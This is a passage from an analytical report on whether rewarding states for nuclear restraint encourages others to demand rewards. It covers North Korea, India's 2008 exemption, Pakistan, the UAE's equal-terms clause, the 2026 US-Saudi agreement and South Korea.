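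The statements by Iraq and Russia show that the deal caused resentment among states that received less and weakened the case against other suppliers. Neither statement shows a government starting a weapons programme in order to be paid.

### North Korea's own return for more

There is much better evidence that North Korea itself learned to ask for more. At talks in Kuala Lumpur in 2000, its diplomats asked for a billion dollars to stop exporting missiles. The American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, refused to pay cash for "stopping what it shouldn't be doing in the first place". Foster-Carter thought this position was hard to defend after the 1994 deal, especially as the missile exports, unlike the nuclear activity, broke no international law.

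North Korea had more success in seeking payment over the suspected underground site. Washington obtained access in 1999 after increasing its food aid, and the inspectors found empty tunnels. Washington's uncertainty about the site was enough to bring a payment, much as Benson and Wen's model would predict.

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the United States and four other governments negotiated another freeze. In 2007 they promised North Korea the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil to disable its Yongbyon plants. Another deal in February 2012, this time for food, collapsed within weeks. In both deals, North Korea again obtained promises of aid by agreeing to limit a programme it had already agreed to freeze in 1994.

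As with the kidnappings in Brazil, payment encouraged those who had already received it to try again. A state that has been paid to freeze its weapons program knows the payer's negotiators, what the payer fears and roughly how much it will spend, and it still has its engineers. Other states have none of these advantages, so North Korea's repeated demands are weak evidence of how they would behave.

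Payment may not explain all of North Korea's conduct either. The United States had suspected the enrichment programme since 1997 or earlier, when work on the reactors had barely started. Cha and Kang describe two readings of the 2002 admission. Hardliners took it as proof that the regime's intentions had never changed. Others attributed the programme to fear of an American attack, and saw the admission as an attempt to draw a reluctant administration into talks. If the hardliners were right, North Korea was cheating on one deal while collecting its benefits, which is a different problem from building a programme in order to sell it.

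### How much the record can rule out

No state clearly imitated North Korea, which counts against the strong claim that payment sets off a wave of weapons programmes. It is much weaker evidence against a modest effect, because so few states start programmes at all. Libya's revival and Syria's reactor are the only two entries in the table that look like fresh starts between 1994 and 2002. If the deal had doubled the expected number of starts in that period from two to four, and each start were independent of the others, there would still be about a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer. The record is therefore compatible with either no effect or a doubling.

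Motives are also hard to establish. Governments rarely write down that they want a bomb in order to trade it away, and the archives of Iran and Syria are mostly closed. A Libyan official might have mentioned the reactors promised to North Korea at a meeting in 1995 without leaving any trace that historians could find.

If several governments had considered imitating North Korea by threatening to build a weapon, but decided that the risk was too high, the historical record would look the same as if none had considered it. Paying might still be dangerous in that case, because the next government might judge the risk differently.

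North Korea's experience also did little to recommend its method to other states. Famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of its people while it was collecting fuel oil. Most American sanctions stayed in place, and Laney pointed out that normal relations still depended on progress over missile sales, human rights and the remains of missing American soldiers. A foreign ministry reviewing the deal in 2001 would have seen oil, food and a building site where two reactors were supposed to be nearing completion. In the earlier inequality, both the expected payment and the chance of receiving it looked smaller than in 1994. A generous deal with a more comfortable country might attract more imitation if the payer honoured it promptly.

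### The lesson others draw now

North Korea had about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 40 more, according to estimates published in 2025. In September 2022 it passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible, and Kim Jong Un has said he will not bargain the weapons away.

Others are now said to conclude from North Korea's history that finishing a bomb protects a country from attack, a lesson that has little to do with the reactors and oil in the 1994 deal. North Korea finished its bomb and has not been invaded, while Iraq, Libya and Iran did not finish theirs and were all attacked. Iraqis were making part of this comparison before the 2003 war. An editorial in an Iraqi daily, reported in CBS News' *Iraq Accuses U.S. Of Double Standard*, complained that Washington was threatening Iraq, which claimed to be cooperating with inspectors, while North Korea had just expelled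 them. North Korea's foreign ministry made the argument itself in March 2011, when it described Libya's disarmament as a trick that had left the country open to attack.

A government persuaded by this comparison wants the weapon and would be hard to buy off. Dalton finds that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are American allies, whereas in earlier decades the concern was North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He attributes the allies' interest to growing threats, including North Korea's arsenal, and to doubts about whether the United States would still defend them. Some may want firmer American commitments in return for continued restraint, but they would hardly be following North Korea's example.

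## India: who asked for the same treatment after 2008

India finished its bomb too, and the United States later helped it gain access to the world's reactors and uranium. India had never signed the NPT. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly. The United States responded to the first test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on rules for nuclear sales. From 1992 the group required any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear powers to put all its nuclear plants under IAEA inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. India refused, so most foreign suppliers could not sell to it until the group exempted it in 2008.

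### What India received and what it gave

The *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (July 2005) set out the bargain. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law, and to work with allies to change international rules, so that India could trade freely in civil nuclear technology. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civil ones to IAEA inspectors, and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. India would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and support a treaty to end production of bomb material.

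Three further steps put this into effect. The U.S. Congress's *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006), or Hyde Act, allowed the president to waive the requirement of full-scope safeguards for India if the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to permit the trade. A bilateral agreement in July 2007 covered reactors, technology and fuel. It also promised American support for an Indian fuel reserve and let India reprocess used American fuel in a new plant under inspection. The Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) then allowed all members to sell to India's inspected plants, and Congress approved the bilateral agreement within weeks.

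India decided which plants counted as civil. It left eight power reactors and its existing enrichment and reprocessing plants outside the inspections, and could go on making bomb material there.

The documents differ on what would happen if India tested again. The Hyde Act requires the United States to stop its nuclear exports. The bilateral agreement lets either government withdraw on a year's notice but specifies no penalty for a test. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) pointed out that the waiver set no conditions and did not say that trade would stop. Nicholas Burns, the under secretary of state who led the American negotiators, said that Washington would ask for its technology and fuel back (Krishnaswami, *India's offer to commit facility made difference*, 2007). That threat may weaken over time. In *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, George Perkovich expected India to stockpile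 enough imported fuel within a few years to withstand an interruption. He also expected countries with reactors on order to oppose sanctions.

### Forgiveness after thirty-four years

The Bush administration mainly sought a strategic partnership with India rather than nuclear restraint. According to Perkovich, the deal's champions wanted a strong partner against China, so they persuaded the president to instruct negotiators that the terms should not constrain India's strategic capabilities. In *Assessing the India Deal*, Carter (2006) told the Senate that Washington was giving India nuclear recognition in return for a strategic partnership, which he thought a reasonable basis for a deal. He was less impressed by India's promise to control its exports, because a United Nations resolution already required this.

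At the same hearing, Gallucci (2006), in *The Proposed US - India Nuclear Deal*, suggested a real exchange of trade for restraint, in which India would be allowed nuclear trade if it accepted a verifiable ban on making more material for weapons. India would have kept its existing bombs but had to choose between a larger power industry and a larger arsenal. Gallucci admitted that India would not accept such terms soon.

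India's deal was closer to forgiveness than to payment. Other governments lifted a penalty for something India had done decades earlier and did not have to undo. Forgiveness can still affect other states, but mainly those that want a bomb for their own reasons and fear the penalty. Carter thought the deal suggested that "forgiveness will eventually come to proliferators who wait", and that a country like Brazil might one day be tempted.

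But India waited 34 years, from 1974 to 2008, for its penalty to end. If a penalty causes the same loss every year, and the state discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year, the total loss over 34 years is about 81 per cent of the loss from a permanent penalty. The prospect of forgiveness therefore removes only about a fifth of the loss. The wait is even more discouraging for a state that wants only the reward. In the earlier illustration, the payment was worth 4 and a believable programme cost 1. A payment of 4 that arrives after 34 years is worth about 0.76 today, so the programme would not be worth starting even if nobody punished it and payment were certain.

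This calculation depends heavily on the delay. If India's example led the next state to expect forgiveness after ten years, that expectation would remove about three-fifths of the loss. This is a reason to take Carter's worry seriously, even though India's own path was unattractive.

### What the critics predicted

Joe Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wrote after the waiver that Pakistan and Israel were "sure to demand equal treatment". Both had already made their requests. He added that countries such as Japan might reconsider their nuclear options.

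Gallucci went further, asking how the United States would avoid offering a similar deal to Brazil, Argentina or South Korea if they decided to acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that dozens of countries able to build such weapons had not done so, partly because of a norm against new nuclear powers, and that abandoning that norm would "open the door to the true proliferation of nuclear weapons". Gallucci had negotiated the 1994 deal with North Korea, so he almost certainly did not object to inducements in principle.

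Carter expected less damage. He thought North Korea and Iran had deeper reasons for their programmes and would take little notice of India's treatment. He worried both about states that might be tempted and about the treaty's loyal supporters, whose export controls keep technology from others. If Washington made an exception for its friend India, China might do the same for Pakistan, and Russia for Iran. He judged the damage real but "probably manageable".

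Others were concerned mainly with the rules. Squassoni (2007), in *The India Nuclear Deal*, rejected the common complaint that it was hypocritical to reward India while punishing Iran, because Iran had signed the treaty and cheated, whereas India had never signed. She objected that Bush had been urging other countries to do without enrichment and reprocessing, and had now accepted India as a legitimate reprocessing state. Dhanapala and Kimball (2008), in *A Nonproliferation Disaster*, thought the deal would create a dangerous distinction between "good" and "bad" proliferators. Kimball directed the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigned against the exemption.

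Perkovich thought the way governments approved the deal did further harm. Any member of the Suppliers Group could have blocked the waiver, and diplomats from several smaller members told him their governments disliked it but went along because they feared political and economic penalties from the United States, France, Russia and India. If he is right, the consensus requirement offers less protection against future exceptions than it appears to, at least when the state asking for one has a large market.

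### The case for the exemption

Burns argued that the deal would encourage good behaviour. In Iran Watch's *Press Briefing with Undersecretary for Political Affairs R. Nicolas Burns* (2007), he said its message to countries like Iran was that they "will not be penalized" if they play by the rules. India had not spread nuclear technology, as North Korea had, or broken its obligations, as Iran had. The deal would also put most of India's civil reactors under inspection.

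A reporter at the briefing disputed India's record. The State Department had penalised at least seven Indian entities in two and a half years for weapons-related transfers to Iran, and a former head of India's civil nuclear programme was also under American sanctions. Burns replied that he knew of no involvement by the Indian government.

By Burns's standard, a state is responsible if it keeps its promises and doesn't sell nuclear technology, even if it builds the bomb. A government that accepted his argument could conclude that building a weapon is forgivable for a state that never signed the NPT, but almost no state is in that position. Governments that had signed and abstained had behaved at least as responsibly as India, and had submitted all their plants to inspection in order to trade. They had reason to resent the deal, but it gave them little incentive to follow India's example.

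VOA reported that Burns had also told the Senate in November 2005 that the United States did not plan to offer such cooperation to any other country. This fits poorly with his message to Iran, because a deal meant only for India set no precedent but gave Iran no reason to behave better. If the deal instead rewarded a kind of conduct, it was a precedent, and other states could try to qualify. The claim that India was unique is the better answer to Gallucci, because it implies that other states would not get the same deal.

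### Pakistan's and Israel's demands

Pakistan did not accept that India was unique. In March 2006 its foreign ministry declared that it had "the same claim and expectation", according to Squassoni's *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact*. The ministry pointed out that Pakistan was short of fossil fuel and already had power reactors under inspection. The Bush administration refused, mainly because Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb, had run a network that sold nuclear technology abroad.

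Pakistan tried again in 2010, when the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Double Standards & Pakistan’s Quest for Nuclear Power* (2010) reports that Pakistan's ambassador publicly asked in February for an agreement like India's. American officials discussed nuclear cooperation with Pakistani ministers in March and did not rule out further talks. Daniel Markey of the Council on Foreign Relations gave Pakistan "zero chance" of a similar deal, since neither Congress nor the Suppliers Group would approve it. No deal followed, and in May 2016 Pakistan applied to join the Suppliers Group, a week after India, but the group admitted neither country.

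Pakistan did obtain reactors from China. By 2010 China was planning to add two power reactors to the two it had agreed to supply earlier. Squassoni said that going ahead would be a blatant violation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. China built them anyway, along with two larger ones at Karachi, and all four were running by 2022. India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, had predicted in 2007 that there would be no "copycat deal" between Pakistan and China, Deen reported at the time.

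The Indian deal probably did not cause these sales. China had long supplied Pakistan and, when it joined the group in 2004, announced that some of this cooperation would continue. But the exemption made it harder for the United States to object, just as its offer of reactors to North Korea had weakened its case against Russia's sale to Iran.

Israel made its request more quietly, in a paper its officials circulated to the Suppliers Group in March 2007. The paper proposed general criteria that would have exempted both India and Israel from full-scope safeguards. The group did not adopt the criteria, and its 2008 waiver covered India alone. Israel and Pakistan already had arsenals, so neither threatened to build a first weapon when it asked for the same terms as India.

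### Complaints from states without such a claim

Other governments used the exemption to support demands they already had. In July 2008 a North Korean diplomat said that the reactor promised in 1994 would have to start operating before his country finished disarming. Perkovich reports that when someone asked whether any American official had agreed to this sequence, the diplomat answered, "You did it for India." He explained that North Korea did not need to resemble India, because the deal showed that the United States could treat a state differently whenever it chose to. Some Iranians said privately that they hoped the world would come to accept their country's enrichment because Iran, too, was important.

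States that had kept their promises also complained. At the 2010 conference to review the NPT, the 118 members of the Non-Aligned Movement said that India had received more than the treaty's own members. They pressed for language that would limit India's benefits and protect their own right to choose how they made nuclear fuel, and they partly succeeded on both points. The United Arab Emirates obtained a clause in its own agreement with Washington that promised it equal terms.

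South Korea's case shows how hard it is to attribute such demands to India's example. Squassoni expected South Korea to seek general consent to reprocess American fuel, which the United States had previously given only to Japan and the European Union's nuclear states, Britain and France. She accepted that South Korea might have asked even without the Indian deal, but thought the deal improved its chances.

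### More bomb material in Pakistan

The best evidence that the deal encouraged weapons work comes from Pakistan. In August 2007 the body that controls its arsenal warned that the agreement would let India produce significant quantities of bomb material. India was short of uranium, and imported fuel for its civil reactors would free its own supply for weapons. Squassoni wrote in 2010 that the deal seemed to have accelerated Pakistan's uninspected production of plutonium and enriched uranium. Pakistan had also hardened its opposition to talks on a treaty to end such production.

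Pakistan had planned its third plutonium reactor at Khushab before 2005, as Perkovich notes, so not all of the expansion can be a response to the deal. Pakistan wanted more material because it expected India to have more, and it would have had the same reason if India had discovered a large uranium mine at home. Moral hazard is therefore the wrong explanation, even if the deal did speed up the work. A rival's buildup is a serious drawback of helping a state that keeps its arsenal. Paying a state that really gave up its weapons would not provoke rivals in the same way, because they would have less to fear.

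### Whether anyone else started a programme

There is no good evidence that any state without nuclear weapons began a programme because of India's exemption. Kristensen and Korda count nine nuclear-armed states in 2026, the same nine as in 2008. Gallucci's three examples, Brazil, Argentina and South Korea, have all stayed in the NPT without building a weapon. South Koreans now debate whether to build one, but North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection are enough to explain this. As with the 1994 deal, a small effect could easily escape notice.

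The closest example of a change in conduct comes from an official who told Perkovich in 2009 that at least one country with ambitions for an advanced nuclear industry had put off accepting the Additional Protocol because its leaders were dismayed by India's reward. Perkovich does not name the country, and the account rests on a single conversation. If the account is accurate, the deal left inspectors with fewer powers in a state that might one day be able to build a bomb. But the official described the leaders' resentment and did not say that they planned to seek a similar reward.

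India's route was also nearly impossible to copy. In the Hyde Act, Congress said nuclear cooperation with a country that had never joined the NPT would be in America's interest if the country had a "functioning and uninterrupted democratic system", a responsible record on nuclear exports and a foreign policy in line with Washington's. Only India, Pakistan and Israel had never joined, and all three had built weapons long before the act. A treaty member that built a bomb would need a future Congress to write different criteria for it to get the same treatment.

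### How large the reward turned out to be

India gained uranium quickly. By early 2009 it had arranged to buy 2,000 tonnes of uranium and six more reactors from Russia, and was negotiating with France for another 300 tonnes of uranium a year. American reactor makers gained much less, and by 2026 none had completed a new power reactor in India. A liability law that India passed in August 2010 exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes doubts about whether the law was compatible with an international convention on nuclear damage. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced it with a law that reduces suppliers' exposure and lets private companies run reactors.

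The United States has supported full Indian membership of the Suppliers Group since November 2010. China has resisted admitting India without agreed criteria for states outside the NPT, and India had not joined by the end of 2025. Pakistan's claim has thus helped to delay India's membership, though Pakistan has not gained membership itself. Pakistan still accepts inspections plant by plant, and signed another agreement for a single facility in September 2026, according to South Asian Voices.

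### What refusing Pakistan changed

Of the three nuclear-armed states that asked for an exemption, only India received one. In the earlier illustration, starting a real programme for the money was worthwhile only if the chance of payment was better than three in four. A government judging by these three cases would put its chance at one in three, or lower if it had no large market to offer. At those odds it is worth asking for an exemption but not worth starting a programme to get one, which is why the Indian deal could prompt a series of demands without, as far as anyone knows, prompting a new weapons programme.

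Refusing Pakistan did little to stop its demands. It asked in 2006 and 2010, and applied to the Suppliers Group in 2016. But the refusal showed that having a bomb was not enough to get the same treatment as India. Perkovich thinks the main exporters favoured India because of the size of its market, which Pakistan and Israel could not match. Washington also wanted a democratic partner against China, and a state cannot gain any of these advantages by enriching uranium.

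If the United States had given Pakistan the same terms in 2010, other governments could have drawn the much more dangerous conclusion that Washington would forgive any nuclear-armed state once it needed that state's help. Pakistan had a record of nuclear exports that Burns would have called irresponsible, and its leverage came mainly from the war in Afghanistan. China's reactors reduced what Pakistan lost by the U.S. refusal, but they did not give it the recognition or the access to other suppliers that India had won.

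Perkovich proposed a middle course, in which the Suppliers Group would set criteria for trade with both Pakistan and Israel that India would have met before its own deal. He thought this might induce Pakistan to take useful steps and feel less unfairly treated. The proposal would improve the trade prospects of two states that already have nuclear weapons. If the criteria applied only to countries that had never joined the NPT, the proposal would offer nothing to a treaty member considering building its first weapon.

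## States that had already abstained and asked for better terms

India, Pakistan and Israel all had weapons when they asked for an exemption. States without weapons have also asked for better terms after seeing a neighbour get more or give up less than they did. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) foresaw this in 2009 and secured a remedy in its nuclear agreement with the United States.

### The Emirati promise and its equal-terms clause

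American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a formal cooperation agreement with Washington, known as a 123 agreement. The UAE had already announced in 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad and do without enrichment and reprocessing. The two governments signed an agreement in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to make this policy legally binding. Article 7 of the final text, printed in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), forbids the UAE to possess enrichment or reprocessing plants. No country had accepted this obligation in a 123 agreement before. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before it could receive American nuclear exports. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program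 and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

In return, the UAE gained access to American nuclear technology for 30 years and a promise that Washington would try to ensure a reliable fuel supply. The United States conceded little for this restraint, but the UAE was giving up something it had already decided to do without. President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region, and American officials came to call its terms the "gold standard".

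The equal-terms clause is in an agreed minute at the end of the agreement. The United States confirms that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons under an agreement of the same kind. If one of those countries gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details, and the United States must then consult it "regarding the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality.

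The remedy is weaker than the promise. Washington has to discuss better terms, but it can refuse them because any amendment needs the consent of both governments. If the UAE started enriching uranium without US agreement, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. Washington also has to disclose a neighbour's terms only as far as American law and its agreements with that neighbour allow.

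Obama told Congress that the clause follows a provision in the 1981 US agreement with Egypt. The UAE therefore did not need the example of India's exemption to ask for equal terms.

### What a later concession costs

A generous deal with one state can lead the payer to pay more for restraint it has already bought from others. Suppose it has paid three states 1 each, and a fourth asks for 4 in return for restraint that is worth 10 to the payer. The fourth deal alone gains the payer 6. If the other three then get their payments raised to 4 as well, the payer spends another 9 and ends up 3 worse off than if it had refused the fourth state. If only one of them gets the increase, the payer still gains 3.

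This arithmetic assumes that the payer can match the better terms with money. When the better term is permission to enrich uranium, matching it means accepting less restraint. A state that does not want a bomb and threatens nobody could then acquire an enrichment plant because its neighbour was allowed one. Demands for equal terms are more dangerous here than in the earlier examples, where they only raised the payer's bill.

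### Iran's enrichment and the Emirati complaint

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme and accept stricter inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, up to 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. The UAE, which had never broken its nuclear obligations, had promised not to enrich at all.

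That September Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that the UAE's ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, had told him by phone that the UAE no longer felt bound by its 2009 agreement. CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium* took this to mean that the UAE might seek the right to enrich. Israel National News reported that Royce himself inferred from the remark that enrichment "was under consideration". Royce was a leading opponent of the Iran deal, and his testimony is the only public evidence of what al-Otaiba said.

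The UAE's embassy replied that the government had "not formally changed its views" on the agreement or its commitments. An ambassador could still have expressed a different view informally. But in May 2016 al-Otaiba said publicly that "we are not planning to change our position", according to the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact* (2016). At most, this episode shows that the UAE considered reopening the agreement's terms, or wanted Congress to think so.

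The equal-terms clause did not help the UAE in 2015, because it covers only American cooperation agreements, and the Iran deal was not one. Ambassador Al-Otaiba still complained at a later conference that Iran had got the better nuclear deal, according to the news digest Daily Alert's summary of an article by the analyst Yoel Guzansky. Iran had kept its enrichment programme, he said, "while we made a commitment to forgo uranium enrichment".

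Al-Otaiba compared what the UAE and Iran had promised, which a government mainly afraid of Iran would have had little reason to do. Fear would better explain a request for missile defences or a firmer American guarantee. His remarks are fairly good evidence that the Iran deal made the UAE less satisfied with its own, but not that it had a weapons programme. The UAE built no enrichment plant, and by 2024 it had four power reactors running.

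### Saudi Arabia refuses the same terms

Saudi Arabia once seemed likely to follow the UAE. In a May 2008 memorandum with the United States, it said it intended to rely on the international market for nuclear fuel. By 2017 its national atomic energy plan included options for making fuel at home, and in 2023 its energy minister said the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle".

The Iran deal may have contributed to this change. In March 2015, when the terms were nearly settled, Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, told the BBC that Saudi Arabia would want whatever the talks allowed Iran. He no longer held office, but he was plainly demanding equal terms. But Iran had also gone from a few thousand installed centrifuges in 2008 to about 19,000 in 2013, and fear of that growth alone would also have made the Saudi government want to keep the option to enrich.

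Serving Saudi leaders have talked about Iran's weapons rather than its terms. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in March 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports this vow alongside the official Saudi policy that the kingdom's nuclear plans are peaceful. The threat depends on what Iran does, not on what Washington offers, so it is not extortion in the sense used earlier. It may still have helped Saudi Arabia in the talks by making American officials keener to be involved in the Saudi programme.

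Those talks lasted more than a decade. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the resulting agreement, they stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing, and the Trump administration eventually dropped both demands. The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the foundation of a "multi-billion-dollar partnership".

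The agreement does not itself authorise enrichment, but the two governments will spend two years on a joint study, after which they may agree to it in writing. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5 per cent at first, and to 20 per cent after a second study. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study recommended against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years. Two side letters that may contain such details remain classified.

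Inspectors would have less access than in the UAE. The IAEA would apply extra measures, including visits at 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association thinks inspectors would have no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, considers the provisions satisfactory.

Saudi Arabia obtained much better terms than the UAE while promising less restraint. It had no enrichment plant to trade away, so it was well short of the middle range of nuclear progress where Volpe expects states to bargain best. But it could bargain with the prospect of other suppliers. Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes that the kingdom had long said it could turn to China or Russia. The Arms Control Association doubts that either would have supplied enrichment technology, since neither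 has done so yet and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. Still, they could have taken the reactor contracts, which Washington wanted for American companies.

A government that compared the two agreements might conclude that it should turn down the first offer. Waiting costs far less than starting a weapons programme and brings no risk of air strikes, so this lesson could spread more easily than the one critics usually fear, that threatening to build a weapon brings rewards. But waiting also delays nuclear power. The UAE has had nuclear electricity since 2020, while in 2026 Saudi Arabia was still considering bids for its first two power reactors.

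### The agreement in December 2026

The day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 arrangements under which the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco normalised relations with Israel. The text that the administration sent to Congress on 24 August contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), by an analyst at an institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that White House officials still insist on the condition and that Saudi officials have avoided disputing it in public. Saudi Arabia has long wanted an irreversible path to a Palestinian state before it recognises Israel, and Israel's government rejects this.

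As of early December, the agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Aides expected a close vote in the Senate but doubted that Congress could override a veto. The Democrats had won both houses in November, so the next Congress could still obstruct the agreement by other means.

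Opponents in Congress tried to use the UAE's agreement to limit the concessions to Saudi Arabia. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman quoted in WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, wanted approval only if Saudi Arabia accepted "the same gold-standard safeguards as our deal with the UAE". An earlier agreement can give the state offering a deal a reason to refuse better terms, but only until that state makes an exception.

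The United States made its main concessions to Saudi Arabia before it and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, so the war does little to explain them. The administration had told Congress in November 2025 that it would not require an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* notes that the administration acknowledged in the same document that the agreement would fall short of the gold standard. The war may still have made Washington more anxious to keep Saudi Arabia's goodwill.

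### Who might ask next

The UAE has the strongest claim, because this time the better terms are in an American cooperation agreement with a neighbour. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association listed an Emirati request for better terms as a possibility. Washington could reply that it has so far promised Saudi Arabia only a study. It could also withhold some details on the grounds that the side letters are classified, and the UAE would then have to guess what it was entitled to match.

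Iran may be the next state to ask for better terms. It has long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons don't face, and the concession to Saudi Arabia strengthens its case for enrichment, much as a 2015 concession to Iran strengthened the Saudi case. Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. The Arms Control Association expects this to be harder to get if Saudi Arabia might have enrichment technology on its soil much sooner.

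Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution in October to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear pact (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). They called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (quoted in Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Guzansky had made a similar prediction about the Iran deal. He named Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Egypt as countries with nuclear plans of their own, and argued that Iran's terms gave states in the region a justification for enriching uranium.

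Of those four, only Saudi Arabia is known to have negotiated a route to enrichment. Turkey and Egypt are both buying reactors from Russia, which supplies the fuel, so neither has an obvious civil need to enrich. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, complained in September 2019 that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was told it could not have them. But he was comparing Turkey with states that have the bomb, so a deal with Iran or Saudi Arabia would not settle his complaint.

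### South Korea asks for protection

South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and relies on the American promise to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons. On 11 January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk-yeol, said that if the threat from North Korea worsened, his country might acquire nuclear weapons of its own, and could do so quickly. About a week later he said that respecting the NPT was the realistic course.

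In April, Yoon and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration. The United States agreed to create a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments discuss nuclear planning, and to send a submarine armed with nuclear missiles to visit South Korea. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. The United States kept sole control over its nuclear weapons and did not station any in South Korea.

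Volpe, in *Playing With Proliferation* (2023), treats South Korea and Saudi Arabia as countries that use the prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons as leverage. South Korea fits the earlier inequality well. A president's remark takes almost no effort, and an ally runs little risk of attack, so even a modest concession makes the remark worthwhile. South Korea had no enrichment or reprocessing plant at the time, but its advanced nuclear industry made the remark more believable than it would have been from most governments.

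North Korea's behaviour explains the episode at least as well. It had fired a record number of missiles in 2022, and opinion polls found that about 70 per cent of South Koreans wanted their own bomb. President Yoon therefore had good reason to raise the subject even if he expected nothing from Washington. He obtained consultation over nuclear planning, which also fits this account because it addresses the fear that the United States would hesitate to use its nuclear weapons. In Oye's terms, Yoon was probably offering an "explanation" of what South Korea might do if it lost confidence in its ally.

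There is little sign that a payment to another state prompted his remark. The closest model for the new group was NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from the 1960s and whose members were not paid for threatening to build. South Korea is more likely to have learned from its own bargaining with Washington in the 1970s.

Japan did not need to make a similar threat. It had held regular talks with the United States about nuclear deterrence since 2010, and in July 2024 the two governments raised them to ministerial level.

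### Enrichment and submarines

South Korea's requests for nuclear technology rely more on comparison with other states. Since 1988 Japan has had general American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. South Koreans have long resented the difference, and their government sought similar freedom in the talks that led to its 2015 agreement with the United States. The agreement allowed a joint commission to approve enrichment below 20 per cent, but for the next ten years Washington opposed using that procedure.

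That opposition ended in November 2025, when the United States, in a joint statement on trade and security, supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association reports that the two governments are negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme, which will not include American technology. If Saudi Arabia does receive American enrichment technology, South Korea will have grounds to complain again.

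The same statement approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. These submarines need not carry nuclear weapons, but a state may withdraw their fuel from ordinary IAEA safeguards while it is in military use, which makes the material harder to track. In September 2021 the United States and Britain had agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, the first time a state without nuclear weapons had received such an offer. South Korea is more exposed than Australia and could reasonably ask for terms at least as good.

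South Korea had wanted nuclear-powered submarines before anyone promised them to Australia. Moon Jae-in called for them during his 2017 presidential campaign. President Lee Jae-myung asked Trump for submarine fuel in October 2025, arguing that diesel submarines could not stay submerged long enough to track North Korean and Chinese vessels. The Australian deal probably made the request harder to refuse without being the reason for it. South Korea also promised to invest $350 billion in the United States as part of the wider trade deal, so the submarines were hardly a payment for not building nuclear weapons.

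In November 2025 Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, pointed out that South Korea and Australia were going to have nuclear-powered submarines, and said Japan should consider them too. He was discussing Japan's options, not making a request to Washington. On 20 October, ten days before Trump announced his approval for South Korea, Japan's governing parties had agreed to pursue submarines with "next-generation" propulsion.

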